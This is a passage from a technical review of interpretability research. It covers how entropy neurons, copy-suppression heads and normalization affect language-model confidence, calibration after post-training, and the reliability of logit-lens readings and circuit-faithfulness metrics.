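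Ablation would show how much the neurons contribute in each version of a model. Researchers could mean-ablate the same neurons before and after post-training, on the same questions, once with the normalization's denominator free to change and once with it held fixed. If ablation didn't change the gap in calibration error between the two versions, the neurons' response to context would not explain that gap. But mean ablation keeps each neuron's average activation, so it could miss a neuron that had become less active on all inputs.

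To test whether changes in entropy neurons' activations contribute to worse calibration after post-training, researchers could run the base and post-trained models on the same text and give the post-trained model's entropy neurons their activations from the base model. If this improved calibration much more than swapping the activations of other neurons with equally large writes to the residual stream, the changed activations would be part of the cause. The norm of the rest of the residual stream also matters, because the same write shrinks the logits less when that norm is larger.

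No published study appears to have done either experiment. Kuleshova and colleagues ablated entropy neurons in three models but didn't compare base models with their post-trained versions.

Work on stated confidence shows that interventions of this kind are practical. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified a small set of MLPs and attention heads that inflate the confidence post-trained models state in words. Mean-ablating components from this set cut a Llama model's calibration error by 96.9% on one set of factual questions but by only 3.1% on MMLU. Miao and Ungar found that directions taken from base models could still raise or lower the stated confidence of the post-trained versions. Some of what controls stated confidence in the base model therefore remains after post-training, but we can't infer from this what happens to entropy neurons.

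### Output drift and process drift

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, used the logit lens to compare the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B and its post-trained version gave the answer letters after each layer. Where both models chose the same answer, their intermediate predictions were similar, but the post-trained model ended up more confident, which the researchers call confidence drift, or output drift. Where the models chose different answers, their predictions separated sharply at some intermediate layer, which the researchers call process drift.

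Less active entropy neurons would be expected to cause output drift, since they act only in the last layer. Other late components could cause much the same drift by writing more strongly in favour of the chosen answer, so output drift doesn't identify the cause. Process drift is partly a result of how the researchers sorted the questions, because two models that start with similar predictions and end with different answers have to separate somewhere. The sharpness of the split is more informative, because the models could have drifted apart gradually.

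Luo and colleagues also measured how the logit of the predicted token is spread over the layers after the split, by applying a softmax across these layers and taking the entropy of the result. In the post-trained Qwen2.5 14B, this entropy was unusually low where the model was most confident, which they interpret as a sign that its answer is set early and then hardly changes.

By their formula, however, a low value means that a few layers dominate, or that few layers remain after the split. If the logit is 10 in each of four layers, the softmax is uniform and the entropy has its maximum of 1.39 nats. If the logit rises from 4 to 6, 8 and 12, the entropy is only 0.11 nats. This reading fits better with *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), which found that reinforcement learning delays the model's commitment to a prediction. The entropy of intermediate predictions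 fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10 in the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but stayed above 5 nats until layers 15 to 20 in a version trained with reinforcement learning.

Luo and colleagues used both kinds of drift to choose a single temperature for the post-trained model. They used the base model as a reference and needed no labelled answers. On MMLU, the method reduced the calibration error from 10.8% to 2.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 16.7% to 2.4% in Qwen2.5 14B and from 23.8% to 5.2% in Gemma 3 27B. A temperature fitted to labelled answers did only slightly better.

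Dividing all the logits by one number removes most of the error, so the overconfidence on this test behaves much like a uniform increase in logit scale. Less active entropy neurons could cause such an increase, but so could larger weights elsewhere. The correction makes the model's confidence more accurate where the two versions disagree, but it leaves every layer unchanged and doesn't undo the process drift.

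### Repair by fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues restored calibration in four models that were notably poorly calibrated after RLHF or DPO. They fine-tuned the models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the cross-entropy loss on the correct letter. Calibration error on new questions from the same sources fell from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%. Accuracy rose slightly, and the models did about as well as before on tests of response quality. Calibration also improved on science questions from a dataset they hadn't trained on, with a remaining error of 2–7%.

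Temperature scaling worked less well on these models, leaving an error of 6% to 11%. A uniform increase in the scale of the logits therefore can't fully explain their overconfidence, although the results of Luo and colleagues suggest that it does for the three models in that study.

When Xiao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, accuracy rose from 43–63% originally to 60–85%. The trade-off was a calibration error of 5–10%, even with an extra term in the loss to keep it down.

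The repair shows that post-training doesn't permanently remove a model's ability to give calibrated answers, at least for multiple-choice questions. The original mechanism may not have come back, because the new training could have taught the model another way to set the probabilities of the four answer letters. Swapping activations between the models before and after repair would be useful, since their answers are similar but their confidence is very different.

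### Hedging when the model samples its own text

Hedging can also do more harm in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In the earlier copying example, lowering a correct token's probability from 0.99 to 0.95 added only 0.04 nats to the pretraining loss. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own tokens. If an answer needs 20 such tokens and any wrong token would spoil it, the same hedge on each one lowers the chance of success from 82% to 36%. Training therefore creates strong pressure to counteract components that hedge in such places. It could make them less active, or leave them unchanged and strengthen the logits through other parts of the model.

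No published study appears to have measured which of these happens. Researchers could test this on the training runs of Jin and colleagues, which differ in how far entropy fell. They could record the entropy neurons' activations during each run, then reset the activations to their values from before reinforcement learning. If entropy recovered, that would show the neurons contribute to the collapse, whereas little change would mean it has another cause.

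Nobody appears to have studied how post-training changes token-frequency neurons or copy-suppression heads either. Dahiya and Blondin followed suppression only through pretraining. Models trained to reason would be an informative case, since they often have to copy numbers exactly from one step to the next, and a head that suppresses copies could make them lose the reward. Ablating such heads before and after reinforcement learning, on the same written solutions, would show whether training had weakened them.

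## Confidence changes in the last layers and readings of intermediate layers

Luo and colleagues used the logit lens to see which answers two versions of a model favoured after each layer. Such readings can show roughly where in the network a prediction forms, but they are much less reliable for measuring confidence, because several components that set confidence act in the last few layers, after most of the readings.

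### How the two lenses work

A transformer makes its prediction only after its last layer. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to an earlier state instead. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the lens gives the logits

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The model's real logits come from $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, so the lens amounts to setting the output of all the later layers to zero.

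In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed how the logit lens can fail. The later layers' average output may be far from zero, and the model may rely on it as a constant. Layers can also represent the same information along different directions. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the current input token rather than a plausible next one. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens was so biased towards some tokens that its average prediction diverged from the model's by 4 to 5 bits (about 3 nats) at most layers. By comparison, the average predictions of two separate models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

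The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates the directions used at layer $\ell$ into those used at the end of the network, and the vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the later layers' average output. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to minimize

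$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_\ell\right)\right]$$

where $p_\ell$ is the lens's distribution and $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's. The target is therefore the model's own final prediction, whether or not it is right. This gives the lens no incentive to learn facts about the text that the model itself doesn't use.

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens consistently predicted text better than the logit lens in models of up to 20 billion parameters. They also checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the more removing a direction changed the lens's prediction, the more it tended to change the model's output (rank correlation 0.89).

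### Four stages and a name

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, used the logit lens in an account of what layers do at different depths. They studied 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Deleting a layer or swapping it with its neighbour did little damage in the middle of the network but much more at the start and, in most models, at the end. They proposed four overlapping stages:

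1. In *detokenization*, early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. In *feature engineering*, the next layers build up information about meaning.
3. In *prediction ensembling*, many neurons together turn this information into candidates for the next token.
4. In *residual sharpening*, the last layers remove leftover features and settle the final distribution.

The entropy of the lens's readings stayed high through the early and middle layers, then fell steadily from around the midpoint as the readings moved closer to the final prediction. Prediction neurons, which raise the logits of related tokens, were most common about 85% of the way through the network. After that, suppression neurons, which lower those logits, outnumbered them. The last layers also had the largest MLP outputs. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and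 25% were suppression neurons, at least three times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia.

To test the idea of sharpening, Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice. Doing this in the second half of the network lowered the entropy of the final prediction, and doing it 80% to 90% of the way through also improved scores on some benchmarks.

The experiment shows that those layers together make the models more confident, but not that the suppression neurons do, since the repeated layers also contain prediction neurons and attention heads. A suppression neuron can raise entropy by slightly reducing the leading token's logit, or lower it by slightly reducing an unlikely token's logit, as in the rice example.

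A large MLP output can also raise or lower confidence. It sharpens the prediction if it points toward the leading token and flattens it if it lies in the effective null space. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression head 10.7 and several entropy neurons raise entropy in the last two layers. The fall in entropy is therefore a net result, and a particular component's contribution can't be inferred from the name "residual sharpening". Mean-ablating only the suppression neurons would measure their share.

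### The right token with a misleading probability

Suppose the right token, "saffron", already ranks first eight layers before the end and stays first. The table below gives the scores for "saffron", "salt" and "the", in that order. Each score is the dot product of the token's unembedding row and the residual stream before normalization. To keep the numbers simple, the normalization only divides by the norm.

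| Point in the network | Scores | Norm of the stream | Logits from the lens | Probability of "saffron" | Probability using the final norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers before the end | 20, 10, 5 | 4 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Four layers before the end | 40, 20, 10 | 10 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| After the last layer | 60, 30, 15 | 20 | 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The later layers triple the lead of "saffron" over "salt", from 10 to 30, but the probability of "saffron" in the logit lens falls from 0.90 to 0.75 because the norm grows fivefold over the same layers. Entropy neurons could cause some of that growth, but so could any output unrelated to these three tokens. Someone who saw only the lens's probabilities might conclude that the late layers had added evidence against "saffron".

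The last column divides all three states by the final norm, which reverses the trend. Neither column gives the model's confidence at the earlier layers, because the model makes no prediction there.

The lens can also make a prediction look too uncertain. In the middle layers of Llama 2 13B, the attention-sink vector that Cancedda described inflates the norm at the first position and flattens the distribution that the lens produces there.

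The token ranking is the same in every row and with either norm, so the logit lens is a better guide to ranks than to probabilities. (LayerNorm's vector $\beta$ can cause slight exceptions.) Ranks can also show roughly when a token becomes the top prediction, such as about two thirds of the way through the layers. This works only where the lens gives sensible tokens, so it would be unreliable in BLOOM's middle layers.

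For questions from 11 multiple-choice tasks, Belrose and colleagues found the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing and compared it with how late in training the model had settled on its answer. With the tuned lens, questions that took longer to learn also tended to need more layers, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. The tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens on eight of the tasks, and on two of those eight the logit lens correlation was negative. Even with the tuned lens, a claim about the exact layer at which a prediction forms would be too precise.

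### How a trained correction hides a regulator

The tuned lens is only a partial remedy for the misleading probabilities, because it learns to match the final distribution partly by building the later layers' usual effects into the reading. Suppose that in two equally common kinds of context, the logits before the last layer are 4 for "saffron" and 2 and 1 for the other two tokens. An entropy neuron in the last layer halves all the logits in the first kind of context and does nothing in the second, so the final probability of "saffron" is 0.63 in the first and 0.84 in the second.

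Just before the last layer, the logit lens gives 0.84 in both kinds of context, so the neuron's effect appears as a drop to 0.63 in one of them. If the tuned lens can't distinguish the two kinds, the reading that best matches the final distributions is their average, 0.74. Although the neuron only lowers confidence, the last layer then seems to lower it in one kind of context and raise it in the other, with no effect on average.

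The tuned lens may hide more than the average effect. An entropy neuron reads the residual stream, so some of the information that activates it is often present a layer earlier. The matrix $A_\ell$ can copy part of that signal into the null space, where it shrinks the lens's logits much as the neuron will later shrink the model's. A strong regulator could therefore be active in the last layers even if the tuned lens shows steady entropy there.

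The tuned lens can therefore support claims about what a layer's state predicts about the final output, including its confidence. The lens's probabilities may be well calibrated, but that calibration comes from the final distribution it was trained to match. Ablating a neuron and measuring the change in the model's actual output is a better way to see the neuron's effect, because the result doesn't depend on a lens.

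The same problem affects lenses transferred between models. Belrose and colleagues found that on a set of conversations, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B matched the output of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna. But if fine-tuning had changed how strongly a regulator acts, the transferred lens would still reflect the regulator's average effect in the base model. Comparing confidence before and after post-training is therefore better done with a newly trained lens or the final outputs.

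### A late correction in calibration

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) used the logit lens to measure accuracy and calibration error after each layer on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. In Phi-2, whose layers run from 0 to 31, accuracy stayed near chance until about layer 22 and levelled off by layer 26. Calibration error kept rising until around layer 28, then fell through the last layer while accuracy hardly changed. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern. Joshi and colleagues conclude that models first become overconfident and then go through a "confidence correction phase".

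The calibration error at the last layer is real, because there the lens gives the model's actual output. The peak at layer 28 is less certain. In the table above, confidence in the lens falls over the last layers only because the norm grows, and on a set of questions this could look like overconfidence followed by correction. Joshi and colleagues note that in image-recognition networks, by contrast, trained classifiers were best calibrated in the middle layers and worse near the end. Both the networks and the method differ, so the comparison doesn't show which explains the different results. Repeating the Phi-2 measurements with the tuned lens would show how much the peak depends on the choice of lens.

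To test the role of the null space, Joshi and colleagues removed the 5%, 10% or 15% of directions with the smallest singular values from Phi-2's unembedding matrix. Accuracy stayed about the same, and calibration sometimes improved slightly and sometimes worsened slightly. They interpreted this as evidence that the null space plays a limited role. But the test can't measure the effect of entropy neurons, because it leaves the residual stream, and therefore the denominator of the final normalization, unchanged. The right test would remove the null-space part of the stream before the normalization, and Stolfo and colleagues' ablations suggest that this would matter in Phi-2.

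Entropy neurons can't explain the whole correction, because they act in the last layer and the calibration error starts to fall two or three layers earlier. Unless that early fall is an artifact of the lens, other components must cause it.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a direction that controls calibration. They averaged the normalized changes that Phi-2's last three layers make to the stream, then added a multiple of this average to the stream. This lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy, and a direction found on humanities questions also worked on other subjects. The direction lies mostly outside the null space. Similar directions gave inconsistent results in Mistral and the Llama models.

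Adding the later layers' average change at an intermediate layer resembles adding the tuned lens's constant $b_\ell$, so an improvement there may only mean that the reading has moved closer to the final one. Any long enough vector that favours no answer will also shrink the logits, which helps whenever a model is overconfident. Comparing the average change with random vectors of the same length would show whether its direction helps more than a random one.

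The correction phase was clearest on MMLU. On tests of grammar, everyday reasoning and film reviews, accuracy kept rising until late in the network, so Joshi and colleagues couldn't separate improvements in calibration from improvements in accuracy.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, found the same rise and fall in three chat models that judged whether news articles were real or fake, across all nine combinations of model and dataset. They warn that only the upper layers are informative, because in the middle layers the lens's top token is often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter.

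Singh and colleagues then tested articles that another model had rewritten in the style of respected newspapers or tabloids. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, and the calibration error rose by 0.23 to 0.35. They conclude that the rewriting breaks the correction, but their averages for Llama 3 8B on one dataset suggest otherwise. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error, which was 0.335 on the rewritten articles. Accuracy was about 49%, so the model's final confidence was therefore at most 82% on average, compared with at least 85% on the original articles. Confidence fell slightly, but far too little to match the fall in accuracy. Whatever lowers confidence in the late layers apparently didn't respond to how much worse the answers had become.

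### Models that run the same layers several times

A looped model passes the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. Some looped models also have layers that run only once, before the block (the prelude) or after it (the coda). In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared several such models with ordinary transformers.

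In models with a coda, the prediction and suppression neurons tended to be in the coda. This may be because a neuron inside the loop acts on every pass. A neuron that lowered a logit by 1 on each pass would lower it by 4 after four passes and by 8 after eight. A neuron in the coda acts once, however many passes come before it, which is useful in models such as Parcae that are trained with a varying number of passes. This explanation is untested, and the count covers only neurons that raise or lower the logits of particular tokens, not entropy neurons.

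Ouro, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, has no coda, and its prediction and suppression neurons are inside the loop. On school science questions, the accuracy of its logit-lens predictions rises toward the end of a pass, drops in the early layers of the next pass and then rises again. Blayney and colleagues infer that these early layers convert the residual stream from a form suited to predicting tokens back into one suited to further processing. In such a model, the correct token can stop ranking first in the lens while the final answer stays the same, so even a token's rank can be misleading.

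Within each pass, the entropy of the readings changed much as it does in comparable ordinary transformers. But Blayney and colleagues saw no meaningful fall in entropy from one pass to the next. Lad and colleagues found otherwise when they repeated late layers in ordinary models, which had never been trained to run a layer twice. Extra passes alone therefore don't make a network's predictions more confident.

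## How these components mislead circuit analysis

Confidence-regulation components also distort the search for circuits, and they can cause a different error at each step. To find a circuit, researchers estimate each component's effect, choose a metric, ablate parts of the model and keep the smallest set of parts that still does the task.

### Estimates with the normalization frozen

Direct logit attribution holds the denominator of the final normalization fixed, so it would miss the entropy neuron in the earlier example, whose output of norm 7.5 shrank every logit by a fifth.

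Direct logit attribution can also be inaccurate for ordinary components. Baroni and colleagues removed each attention head's output from the final residual stream of GPT-2 small, recomputed the normalization and measured the change in the correct token's logit. Direct logit attribution was off by 49% of the average size of this change (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). The error was 58% in the fine-tuned control copy. It was necessarily zero in the model without LayerNorm, because that model's logits are a linear function of the final residual stream.

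The error could be smaller for a logit difference than for a single logit. If removing a head scales up all the logits by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by 0.3, but a logit difference of 3.56 rises by only 0.07.

The remedy is to compare ablations with the LayerNorm denominator free and fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did. For last-layer neurons this takes little compute, because only the normalization and the unembedding need to be rerun. Attribution is exact in a model without LayerNorm, but entropy neurons have no effect in such a model, so switching to one doesn't help with them. According to Baroni and colleagues, methods that split a model's activations into sparse features also most commonly treat the denominator as constant. Circuits built that way leave out any effect that runs through the denominator.

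Attribution patching has a different problem. It uses the gradient of an output score $f$ to estimate, for all components at once, the effect of replacing an activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from another prompt:

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla_a f \cdot (a' - a)$$

Researchers had expected LayerNorm to be a major source of error in these gradient-based estimates. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 name-completion prompts by patching the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small. Removing LayerNorm didn't make the estimates more accurate. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. They suspect the network's other nonlinear operations cause the error. Patching the whole residual stream is a large change, which gradients approximate poorly even without LayerNorm, so LayerNorm might still matter more for single heads or neurons.

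The gradient can underestimate or overestimate an entropy neuron's effect on the logits. If the null-space part of the stream starts at zero, a tiny addition to it doesn't change the stream's length, so the gradient-based estimate for a write of norm 7.5 is zero, but the logits shrink by a fifth. If the write is already there and the researcher removes it, the gradient-based estimate is that the logits will grow by 36%, but they grow by 25%. Exact ablation avoids both errors.

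### What each metric measures

Even an exact ablation can mislead if the metric depends on both which answer the model gives and how confident it is in that answer. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after "John gave a drink to" their logits are 5 for "Mary", 4 for "the" and 1.5 for "John".

| Change | Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | Probability of "Mary" | Loss if "Mary" follows (nats) | Loss if "the" follows (nats) |
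|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 1.34 |
| All logits multiplied by 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 1.21 |
| "Mary" lowered by 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Both names raised by 1 | 3.5 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 2.15 |

"Mary" ranks first in every row. The rescaling keeps the tokens in the same order but lowers the logit difference by 20%, the same amount as lowering "Mary" alone. A researcher who saw only the logit difference couldn't tell an entropy neuron from a copy-suppression head, and would miss the last change, which makes the model's probability that a name comes next much higher.

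A ratio of two logit differences can distinguish the first two changes. The difference between "Mary" and "the", divided by the difference between "Mary" and "John", is 0.29 both before and after the rescaling, but falls to 0.11 when only the "Mary" logit decreases.

The right metric depends on the question:

- To find out which answer the model prefers, count how often the right answer outranks the wrong one.
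- To find out how strongly a component favours one answer over another, use the logit difference, and check whether rescaling could explain the result.
- To find out how sure the model is, use the entropy or the probability of the answer. The loss shows whether that degree of confidence helps.

Counting correct answers misses components that help without changing which answer the model gives, so the logit difference remains useful. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, uses the logit difference but acknowledges that no metric is perfect and that the metric partly defines the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that on name completion, different combinations of method and metric find different sets of heads, and none recovers the full known circuit.

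### Self-repair

After an ablation, later components often make up for part of the missing effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

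Copy suppression causes some of the self-repair in which later heads compensate for ablated ones. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which are copy-suppression heads, accounted for 39% of the total rise. They had less to suppress because the name movers were no longer predicting the right name.

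Suppose the name movers add 2 to the logit of "Mary" and a suppression head responds by subtracting 1.4. Ablating the name movers removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.6. By the formula, 70% of the name movers' effect has been repaired, even though no component has replaced them and the suppression head has only stopped subtracting.

Backup heads, by contrast, do take over. They raise the logit of a name they attend to, but attend less to it when the name movers already predict it. Without the name movers, they attend to the name more and copy it. McDougall and colleagues also tested which part of the name movers' output controls the backup heads. When they removed the part along the correct name's unembedding direction, most backup heads responded much as before, so some other, unidentified information must control them.

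Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text by replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text. For each head, they used the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Self-repair partly made up for the loss of many later-layer heads in several model families, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

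Part of this repair comes from the final normalization. If $S$ is its denominator before the ablation and $S'$ the denominator after it, and no other component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream, and normalization then enlarges every remaining logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, and ablating it makes $S/S'$, the ratio of the old normalization scale to the new one, equal to 1.02. Rescaling raises the logit by 0.30 and losing the head's contribution lowers it by 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's effect.

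For one head in the last layer of Pythia 160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when they substituted output from other text, 99% under mean ablation, and 100% when they set the output to zero.

How much normalization contributes to self-repair is uncertain. Rushing and Nanda give a figure of about 30%, but they describe it in one passage as a share of the head's direct effect and in others as a share of the self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and normalization provides 0.15 of a total self-repair of 0.3, the share is 30% by the first definition and 50% by the second. They also limited the values for individual tokens to between 0% and 100%, and describe the result as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise measurement.

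Their method could also attribute the effects of entropy neurons to normalization. They add up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs, and attribute the remainder to normalization. An entropy neuron has almost no direct effect, so if it became less active after an ablation, the resulting growth in the logits would be included in the remainder. In GPT-2 small, ablating induction heads does make some entropy neurons less active. This problem doesn't arise for heads in Pythia's last layer, because the attention and MLP in each layer run in parallel, so no neuron receives those heads' output.

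A few neurons in the last MLP account for much of the rest of the compensation. They normally lower the correct token's logit, but lower it less when a head that promotes that token is ablated. In Llama 7B, the most important of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible vary between prompts. For a head in Pythia 160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

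Self-repair can even reverse the ranking of heads by measured importance. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored groups of heads in GPT-2 small by how much the logit difference fell when they replaced the heads' outputs with those from another prompt. The backup heads scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. When the team instead patched varying sets of heads and held some later components at their original values, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

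Holding later components fixed doesn't always help. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used it as part of a circuit search, fixing every eligible later head lowered all three circuit-quality scores in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 1.7B, it made circuits more specific to their task but worsened the other two scores.

Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization during an ablation. Freezing prevents changes in the normalization denominator from compensating for the ablation, but it also hides the effect of entropy neurons. The safest course is to run the ablation with and without freezing and report both results.

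### Circuits that outscore the model

Ablations also determine which components a search keeps. If it keeps only components that raise the task score, it will leave out negative heads, and the resulting circuit can do better on the task than the whole model. The usual measure is faithfulness,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. Suppose the helpful components contribute 5 to the logit difference, the negative heads take off 1.5 and the fully ablated model scores zero. A circuit of only the helpful components then has a faithfulness of 5/3.5, or 1.43.

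The search algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) can miss the negative name movers. It removes connections that have little effect on a chosen metric. With the logit difference as the metric, it never found these heads, however low the threshold. It found them when the metric was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model's prediction, but only at a low threshold that also kept many heads outside the known circuit.

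*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) argues against using the divergence at all, because a circuit should preserve the model's performance on the task but may differ from the model in other ways. This is reasonable if the circuit is meant to explain only the choice between two names. But the other tokens matter for explaining why "Mary" gets a probability of 49% and not 90%.

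Some published faithfulness scores are far above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) averaged 5.6 on the MIB leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, so circuits that always matched the model would score 1. The method learns to rank components by training for a large logit difference while lower-ranked components are ablated, and that objective does not limit the difference to the full model's.

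A high score doesn't prove that a search dropped negative heads. The circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 included features with strong effects in either direction. Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit contains the negative heads and recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in their test. But when Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, ablated connections between components instead of whole components, its median score was well above 100%. Even the original kind of test gave scores of tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts, probably because the model's own logit difference there was close to zero. Adding the omitted negative components back to a circuit would show how much of its score above 100% they explain.

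Mueller and colleagues deal with the problem by using two measures:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's connections. CPR is highest for searches that find helpful components, and the 5.6 is a CPR score. CMD is lowest for circuits that match the model, so leaving out a strong negative head makes it worse. If circuits have a faithfulness of 2 at half of all sizes and 0 at the other half, their CPR is 1, which looks perfect, but their CMD is also 1, which is very poor.

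The choice between CPR and CMD can reverse a ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method with Arora and colleagues' method on 12 combinations of model and task. Arora and colleagues' method had the higher CPR, largely because its circuits scored higher than the full model, but it did worse on CMD, averaging about 0.92 against 0.24.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for low ones at others when computing CPR. They also report a score based on how often the right answer outranks the wrong one, which overshooting can't inflate. But this score doesn't measure whether a circuit matches the model's confidence.

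A good circuit-model distance (CMD) doesn't guarantee that a circuit is complete. If a search omits a helpful head and a negative head with equal and opposite effects, the logit difference stays the same. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that a faithful circuit may still lack important components, including ones that inhibit the task. One way to look for missing components is to ablate the same random parts of the circuit and the full model, then check whether the two still behave alike.

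### A two-part explanation

Many of these problems come from using a single number to describe both the model's answer and its confidence. An explanation of a circuit could instead describe the components that select the answer separately from those that set its probability. There appears to be no standard format for this, but the published results on name completion are enough to write a partial version.

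| Components in GPT-2 small | Role in selecting the name | Role in setting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads | Find the repeated name and steer attention away from it | Affect how far "Mary" leads "John" |
| Name movers | Copy "Mary" | Raise the probability of "Mary" |
| Negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 | Usually leave "Mary" on top | Lower the probability of "Mary" |
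| Backup heads | Copy "Mary" more strongly if the name movers fail | Make up for part of the lost lead |
| Entropy neurons | None, if they only rescale the logits | Not measured on this task |

The last row is a gap because nobody appears to have ablated GPT-2 small's entropy neurons on these prompts both with the denominator free to change and with it fixed. The repeated name could well activate these neurons, since they respond to repeated text.

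An explanation of the model's confidence also has to cover whether a name comes next at all. Miller and colleagues point out that the usual mean ablation, which averages over similar prompts with three different names, leaves this decision out of the circuit. Those prompts all call for a name too, so the average preserves that information. Setting outputs to zero would remove that information but disturb the normalization more.

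One objection to separating components that choose the prediction from those that regulate confidence is that copy suppression does both. In the name task, it lowers confidence in "Mary" but leaves it as the top prediction, while in the proverb it can replace "love" with "war". Name movers also do both, because raising a name's logit also raises the model's confidence in that name.

The objection rules out sorting components into two fixed groups, but each component can still have two measurements. For the answer, researchers can count how often ablating it changes the preferred name. For confidence, they can look for the single factor $a$ that, applied to the ablated model's logits $z'$, brings its prediction closest to the original prediction $p$:

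$$\min_a \mathrm{KL}\left(p \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(a z')\right)$$

If this minimum is close to zero, the component did little except change the scale of the logits. For example, if ablating an entropy neuron makes the original logits of 5, 4 and 1.5 all 25% larger, multiplying the enlarged logits by 0.8 restores the prediction exactly. If ablating a suppression head instead raises the "Mary" logit from 5 to 6, the divergence is 0.086 nats, and the best factor, about 0.63, reduces it to 0.013.

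On this prompt, a change of scale can therefore imitate about 84% of the suppression head's effect, even though the head acts on one token. This works because the suppressed token already has the highest logit and there are only two others. If the head lowered "the" instead, or lowered "Mary" enough to put "the" first, no positive scaling factor could reproduce the resulting order. The two measurements should therefore be reported with the set of prompts used, and for head 10.7 that set should include ordinary text as well as the name task.
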